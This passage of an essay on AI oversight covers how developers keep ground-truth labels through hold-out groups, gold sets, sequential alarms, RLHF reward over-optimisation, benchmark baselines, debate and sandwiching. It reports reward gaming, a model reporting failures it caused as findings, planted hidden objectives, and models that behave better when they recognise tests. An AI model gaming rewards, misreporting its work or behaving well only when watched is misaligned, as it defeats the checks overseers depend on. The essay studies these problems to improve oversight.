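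Many people would object that women in the hold-out group give up a useful test for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, every woman eventually gets a less accurate score. They prove that in a large enough population, a hold-out group causes less total harm than either keeping the old score or retraining it on affected records, provided that risks drift gradually and a few other assumptions hold. They also accept that some decisions are too serious for even one patient to go without a score, in which case everyone has to use a less accurate one.

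This reply shows that a hold-out group can reduce total harm, but not why a woman in the group who develops pre-eclampsia had to take the risk. Random selection makes the burden fairer, and asking for consent would make it easier to defend. The ethical case for a hold-out group is strongest when the old score has become doubtful, because women in the group may then be giving up very little.

### Keeping the gold set current

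Checking also depends on a gold set that reflects the current rules. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 expert-labelled posts. The platform changes its policy, experts relabel 60 of the posts, and the score falls to 85%. If the platform has kept the old labels, it can confirm that the model still scores 90% under the old policy, so the model hasn't changed. Each version of the gold set should therefore record the policy its labels follow.

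A gold set from last year contains none of this year's new slang or scams. Every month, experts can add a random sample of recent cases, along with cases that least resemble those already in the set. The platform should report results for the two groups separately, because a growing share of unusual cases would lower the combined score even if the model did as well as before on ordinary ones.

Items also lose their value if they leak into a model's training data or instructions. If 100 of 500 items have leaked and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the rest, it scores 84%, which is four points too high. Comparing its results on old and newly added items can reveal the leak. If the platform replaces a random tenth of the set every month, only 28% of the original items will remain after a year. The platform can still use the retired items to train reviewers.

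### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

The test with 980 cases has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm each time the company runs it. If the company runs it on a new sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains, ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

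Statisticians have developed alarms that a company can check after every case. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines such an alarm as valid if the chance that it ever goes off falsely stays below a chosen limit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) connects these methods to betting, which gives a simple way to build an alarm.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the AI's error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Whenever a reviewer finds an error, the gambler's money doubles, because errors are twice as likely at 2%. Whenever the AI is right, the money is multiplied by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the error rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

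0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality guarantees that someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The company can therefore raise the alarm at $20 and keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, however often it looks.

If the error rate is 2% from the start, this alarm takes about 830 cases on average, but sometimes more than twice as many. It will be slower if the AI works well for a year before getting worse, because the gambler will have lost most of the money by then. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes how to reduce this delay by starting a new bet at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of them succeeds. The company then controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

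These guarantees depend on a correct description of normal conditions, which is harder to get when engineers keep retraining the model. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested alarms designed to have a 10% false alarm rate. With one simple type of model, the actual rate was close to 10% when the alarm tracked predicted risks and 16% when it tracked a transformed version of them. In another test, the rates were 19% and 24%.

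### Who gains from checking

Thirteen full-time reviewers would be a minor expense for a large platform, but it may still decide not to pay for them. A manager who cuts the checking team saves its wages at once. The AI may not get worse for another year, and with less checking the company may not notice when it does. Much of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as users whose posts the AI wrongly removes or applicants it wrongly rejects.

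Checking also benefits other organisations. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI, and each could spend $10,000 a year on checking it. Each hospital's checks are worth $3,000 to its own patients and, because they help the developer fix mistakes, $200 to each of the other 99 hospitals. The total benefit is $22,800, more than twice the cost, but a hospital that considers only its own patients won't pay.

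Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) apply similar reasoning to society in *AI, human cognition and knowledge collapse*. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises their model. In the model, people who work on a problem get an answer and also add a little to shared knowledge. An AI agent gives them the answer without adding to that knowledge. If people then make much less effort, shared knowledge can shrink and stay low. More accurate AI can therefore leave society worse off, because it gives people less reason to try.

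*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. This objection is good where an AI can test its answers, as with computer programs, but weaker for labels that depend on judgement. The paper also points out that people raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and it argues for better collection of validated human knowledge as the remedy instead. Its most important objection is that the model's result depends on how much less effort people make when AI improves, which nobody has measured.

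Some evidence comes from the programming site Stack Overflow, where users answer questions in public and vote on the answers. This creates labelled examples for later readers and for AI developers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in this kind of sharing. A later article, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), reports that July's question total was 78% below the previous July's and 99.3% below the peak of March 2014. That peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

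The loss might not matter if AI replaced only repetitive questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports on research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that after ChatGPT's launch, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. That increase can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the site was getting fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

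Programmers who ask fewer public questions may still be learning as much, by solving the same problems in private conversations with chatbots. The chatbots' developers can see which suggestions failed, but outside researchers and smaller competitors normally can't use those conversations. Even if the labels still exist, fewer people can learn from them or check them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

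A legal duty could make companies pay for checks that mostly benefit others. The EU's AI Act sets two relevant duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. One, to monitor performance, is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* and falls on providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy.

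The other duty is human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on the AI, override its decisions and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and, where relevant, inform the provider.

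An overseer can do all this without ever labelling a random case or judging one before seeing the AI's answer. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control. These checks cover only matches, so they can catch false matches but not people the system failed to recognise.

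Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the accuracy and oversight requirements and deployers' duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as having applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The duty probably has little effect for now, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must check compliance with were also postponed.

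Systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool introduced in early 2027 for years without having to follow the rules, even if changes in the labour market had made it much less accurate.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use of AI systems". The monitoring duty doesn't mention random samples, hold-out groups or human baselines, so a provider might argue that activity logs, complaints and whatever its customers choose to report are enough. A regulator could answer that nobody can evaluate accuracy without knowing the right answers, so the duty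 implies new labels wherever people or later events can supply them.

The European Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could ask providers how many cases people had labelled for each language or group, how they chose those cases, and whether the reviewers had already seen the AI's answer.

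## What does this mean for overseeing more capable AI?

Lenders and platforms got many of their labels from people who were doing another job. Chatbot developers have mostly had to buy theirs by paying people to compare answers. Developers can therefore keep buying labels after a model takes over the work, whereas a lender can't buy labels for loans it never made. But raters are expensive, and developers increasingly use other models in their place. On the hardest tasks, developers may also struggle to find anyone who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

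### From human ratings to AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

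A 1-point gap between two answers' scores means a 73% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one, and a 2-point gap means an 88% chance. The chatbot then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score well. By this stage the reward model has replaced the raters, and people will never read most of the answers it scores.

Raters' choices go out of date when the developer's aims change, just as moderators' labels do. If a company wants its chatbot to refuse fewer medical questions, comparisons made under the old instructions will teach the old behaviour. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives avoiding the need for new human labels after each change as one reason to use AI feedback. The developer writes a short list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, then picks the better-fitting answer from each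 of many pairs, and those choices train the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but none of the labels for harmfulness.

Changing the rule now takes an edit to the list of principles and some computing time. But the new labels reflect how a model interprets those principles. If it misinterprets one, the developer will find out only if people judge some of the same pairs.

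### A score that rises while the answers get worse

A reward model only approximates what raters want, and a chatbot trained hard against it can exploit the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

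The simplest way to optimise is to have the chatbot write *n* answers and let the proxy pick its favourite. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The results below use the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

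| Answers the proxy chooses from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 2.98 | 0.76 |

Choosing from 20,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147 answers.

Part of any high proxy score is luck. If random error in the proxy varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better. This slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may usually have been better in that data, so the proxy rewards length even when the chatbot has begun to ramble. Training the chatbot has changed the answers the proxy has to score, and the proxy's old labels don't cover the new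 ones.

The proxies learned hardly anything from fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons. Beyond that, more labels raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Reusing the same comparisons by training on them four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The usual remedy is to pause periodically, collect new comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of optimisation over *k* rounds raises the gold score by an amount proportional to ln *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round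 but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They have the same problem, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the reference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how much optimisation the preference data behind it could support. A developer deciding how many raters to keep faces this question.

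It is somewhat reassuring that a more capable chatbot, five times as large, did not over-optimise more in the original experiments. But Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, and they warn that their formulas may fail for a system that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. The gold model was also correct by definition, whereas real raters make mistakes. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, a trick that fresh labels from the same viewers would have rewarded again.

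### Fewer generalists, more specialists

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), which cites Business Insider. The people laid off were generalists. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* adds that xAI said it planned to increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

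WIRED reported the same month that more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products had lost their jobs. Some feared they had trained their replacements, according to the journalist Goreja in Business Standard. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects* reports that internal documents seen by WIRED pointed to efforts to automate the rating with data the raters had produced. At least two of the workers alleged that the contractor had dismissed them for organising and speaking up, so automation may not be the whole explanation.

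Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in casilli.fr, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). If so, the cuts mainly affected audit labels. That would help explain why a company might risk the cuts, since measuring a chatbot less doesn't immediately make it worse.

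Replacing generalists with specialists makes sense when a model already writes better than the generalists do. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees. But expertise in protein chemistry doesn't help someone judge whether a reply to a grieving teenager was kind, and a company that keeps only specialists may know little about how ordinary users experience its product.

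Developers can also avoid raters by training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. This has driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming. The approach is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

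### Timing people on longer and longer tasks

Human baselines for advanced models are also becoming scarce, mainly because of their cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise. In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

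According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation gets its human times by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asking them to work fast. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. METR fits a curve to the AI's results to find the task length at which the AI's success rate is 50%.

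The next table shows how the cost would grow if METR wanted three successful attempts at each task and paid $100 an hour (an invented rate).

| Length of task | Cost per task | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300 | $15,000 |
| 16 hours | $4,800 | $240,000 |
| 167 hours, a month's work | $50,100 | $2.5 million |

Failed attempts would add to these sums. If horizons double every seven months, so does the cost of timing people on tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

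By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

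METR already relies on experts' estimates for some tasks without reliable human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how much the human data matter. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method also leaves out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer, which is another case of selective labels. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the baseline is much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how good they are. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

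The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

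*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes to predict how long people would take on a task from how well models perform on it, so that each new benchmark would not need its own human study. Researchers can test these predictions within the range where human times exist. For month-long tasks that few people have attempted under test conditions, the "human baseline" would be an extrapolation from the behaviour of models, and researchers would learn little about people by comparing a new model with it.

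Some baselines are cheap because somebody has already paid for the work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI's output on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. According to Scale AI, freelancers earned $143,991 for the 240 original projects, or about $600 per project. This baseline was a by-product of ordinary business, like a moderator's labels. If clients start giving such projects to AI, there will be fewer new human examples for the next version of the test.

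### Grading by the people who do the work

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got one attempt per task, with no human help and roughly the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

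*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every one of their outputs would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check for completeness and correct arithmetic might well have passed the report.

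A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard either, including the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A model could therefore have the best benchmark scores and still be unable to do the staff's work to their standard.

With so few tasks, the exact scores are uncertain, and another employer might rank the models differently. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing the task was reasonable, but if a later model makes subtly misleading charts, someone at Epoch will have to notice because the test won't detect it.

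Even an expensive human baseline can quickly lose its usefulness. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks from OpenAI that took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to build. Models matched or beat its human baseline soon after its release. This still shows that models improved, but further gains are harder to interpret when the human examples are no longer clearly better.

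### Where methods of oversight get their ground truth

Researchers have proposed several ways for people to supervise models that know more than they do. To test whether a method works, researchers need correct answers from a source other than the supervisors.

Sandwiching experiments get their name because the model's ability lies between that of its supervisors and that of experts. The supervisors try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and then experts assess the results or researchers check them against an answer key. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions and questions about long texts while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These participants did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people without it. The answer keys came from exam-setters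 and people who had read the texts in full.

Weak-to-strong training replaces the non-expert with a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is a reward model's task. In more recent experiments by Goel and colleagues, larger models also outperformed the small models that had labelled their training data. In both studies, the researchers could tell that the student had surpassed its teacher only by using correct labels, because without them each correction the student made would have looked like an error.

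In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues, tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. AI judges did so 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. These are large gains, but the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debaters arguing about whether a new drug policy will work may have no such text to quote.

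AI judges also depend on people for ground truth. The research organisation RAND tested automatic graders on student essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Measured against expert judgement, its best grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Experts also supplied the standard in two of METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

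In all of these experiments, the researcher knows the correct answers but the supervisor doesn't. When no expert can check the answers, a developer has to assume that a method that worked on checkable questions will work equally well on the others. Lenders make the same assumption in reject inference when they apply patterns from approved borrowers to people they refused. The assumption is plausible for questions slightly beyond what experts can check, but weaker for questions far beyond that, where a debater may have learned arguments that no judge can refute, or a judge and the model it grades may share a misconception.

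Developers can gradually test the assumption that a method stays accurate as questions get harder. They could hide the answers to questions that today's experts find easy, measure the method's accuracy, then repeat the test with harder questions to see whether it declines. They could also use questions that later events will answer, such as whether a predicted chemical reaction occurs. If accuracy drops from 90% on easy questions to 80% on hard ones, nobody should expect 90% on questions that experts can't answer at all.

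### When a computer can check the answer

In some fields, the loss of human labels hardly matters. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its models that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one containing only zero. The proof constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

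Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit found no unproved steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.

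Unlike an AI judge, these checkers apply fixed rules of logic, so a persuasive explanation doesn't make them more likely to accept a mistake in the model's reasoning. They can confirm that a proof is valid without a human baseline, and the same program can check the next model's proofs without new labels.

People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. Mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had concerned Banach spaces, the checkers could have accepted a valid proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself therefore traced the definitions in the statement and confirmed that it matched the Hilbert-space problem. People had to judge only a short statement instead of the whole proof, while one checker had gone through 785,092 definitions and results.

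Software tests are a less complete check, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or lack documentation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real programming tasks, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR later reported, in an account of its time horizons, that AI performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. METR also has people examine suspicious successes, because a model may pass a test without doing the task.

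The range of checkable work will probably keep growing as engineers write more precise specifications and scientists run experiments that confirm or refute a model's predictions. Paying experts to grade answers by hand would be a mistake where a reliable checker exists, because the money would do more good in areas without one.

### Honesty and slow harm

Honesty is hard to label because it depends on what a model takes to be true as well as on what is true. Suppose a model tells a user that a medicine is safe, and it isn't. A pharmacist can label the answer wrong, but that label doesn't show whether the model made an honest mistake or learned in training to say what users like to hear. The two faults need different remedies. A true statement can also mislead if the model leaves out something important. Raters can judge whether an answer seems honest, but training on those judgements rewards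 the model for seeming honest, whether or not it is.

Researchers can create ground truth by planting a fault in a model themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the aim. Three teams identified it. This method, like the false threats that airports add to X-ray images, tests only for kinds of fault that somebody knows how to plant.

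Long-term harm is also hard to detect. Suppose relying on a chatbot for personal advice makes people slightly worse at handling disagreements after five years. No rater could see this in a single conversation, and each answer might deserve full marks. In breast screening, a cancer registry records what happened to women after a clear mammogram. No comparable record links people's conversations with chatbots to their later lives, and building one carelessly could violate their privacy. By the time anyone looked for the effect, it might also be hard to find a comparison group of similar people who had not used such a chatbot.

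A randomised trial that started early could measure some of these effects. Researchers could delay a new feature for a random group of willing users, then follow both that group and the other willing users for several years. New models appear so quickly that the results would apply to a product that no longer existed, but they might still show which kinds of harm deserve attention. For a harm that happens only once, such as an AI helping someone to seize control of a government, there can be no useful outcome labels.

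### How far the comparison with the four fields goes

The experience of moderators, lenders, recruiters and doctors applies best to the everyday supervision of AI agents. A company that reviews only the actions its monitoring software flags will overestimate how much the software catches, like a clinic that biopsies only suspicious cases. It also needs to check a random sample of unflagged actions. The people doing the checks can lose practice or defer to the AI, and a second model used as a checker may make the same mistakes as the first.

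In other respects, AI developers are in a better position than lenders. A bank can't both approve and refuse the same applicant, but a developer can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail. It can also let the model make dangerous choices in a simulation where nobody gets hurt. This makes overlap easy to get, and a developer can often find out what a model would do in an unusual case by testing it.

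However, this advantage depends on the model behaving in the simulation as it would in real use. A capable language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave better than usual, whereas a mammography system would not read an image differently because it belongs to a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, though not as well as people, and models have become much more capable since.

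Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. It would take the shortcut in only 0.1% of tests overall. In 3,000 tests, the developer would see about 3 shortcuts instead of 30, and would underestimate the problem by a factor of ten. If the model recognised every test, the developer would see none. More tests of the same kind can't correct this, because the error comes from the difference between tests and real work.

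Developers can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by running the same task with and without clues that it is a test. They can also audit a random sample of real work after the model has finished it. The model then has no artificial scenario to recognise, and because any task might be reviewed, it can't behave well only on the reviewed ones. Platforms use the same random sampling to check removed posts, and here too it needs people who can judge the work. It also finds harm only after it has happened, so it suits frequent, reversible mistakes. If an action could do irreparable damage, a person or a reliable automatic check has to intervene before the model acts.
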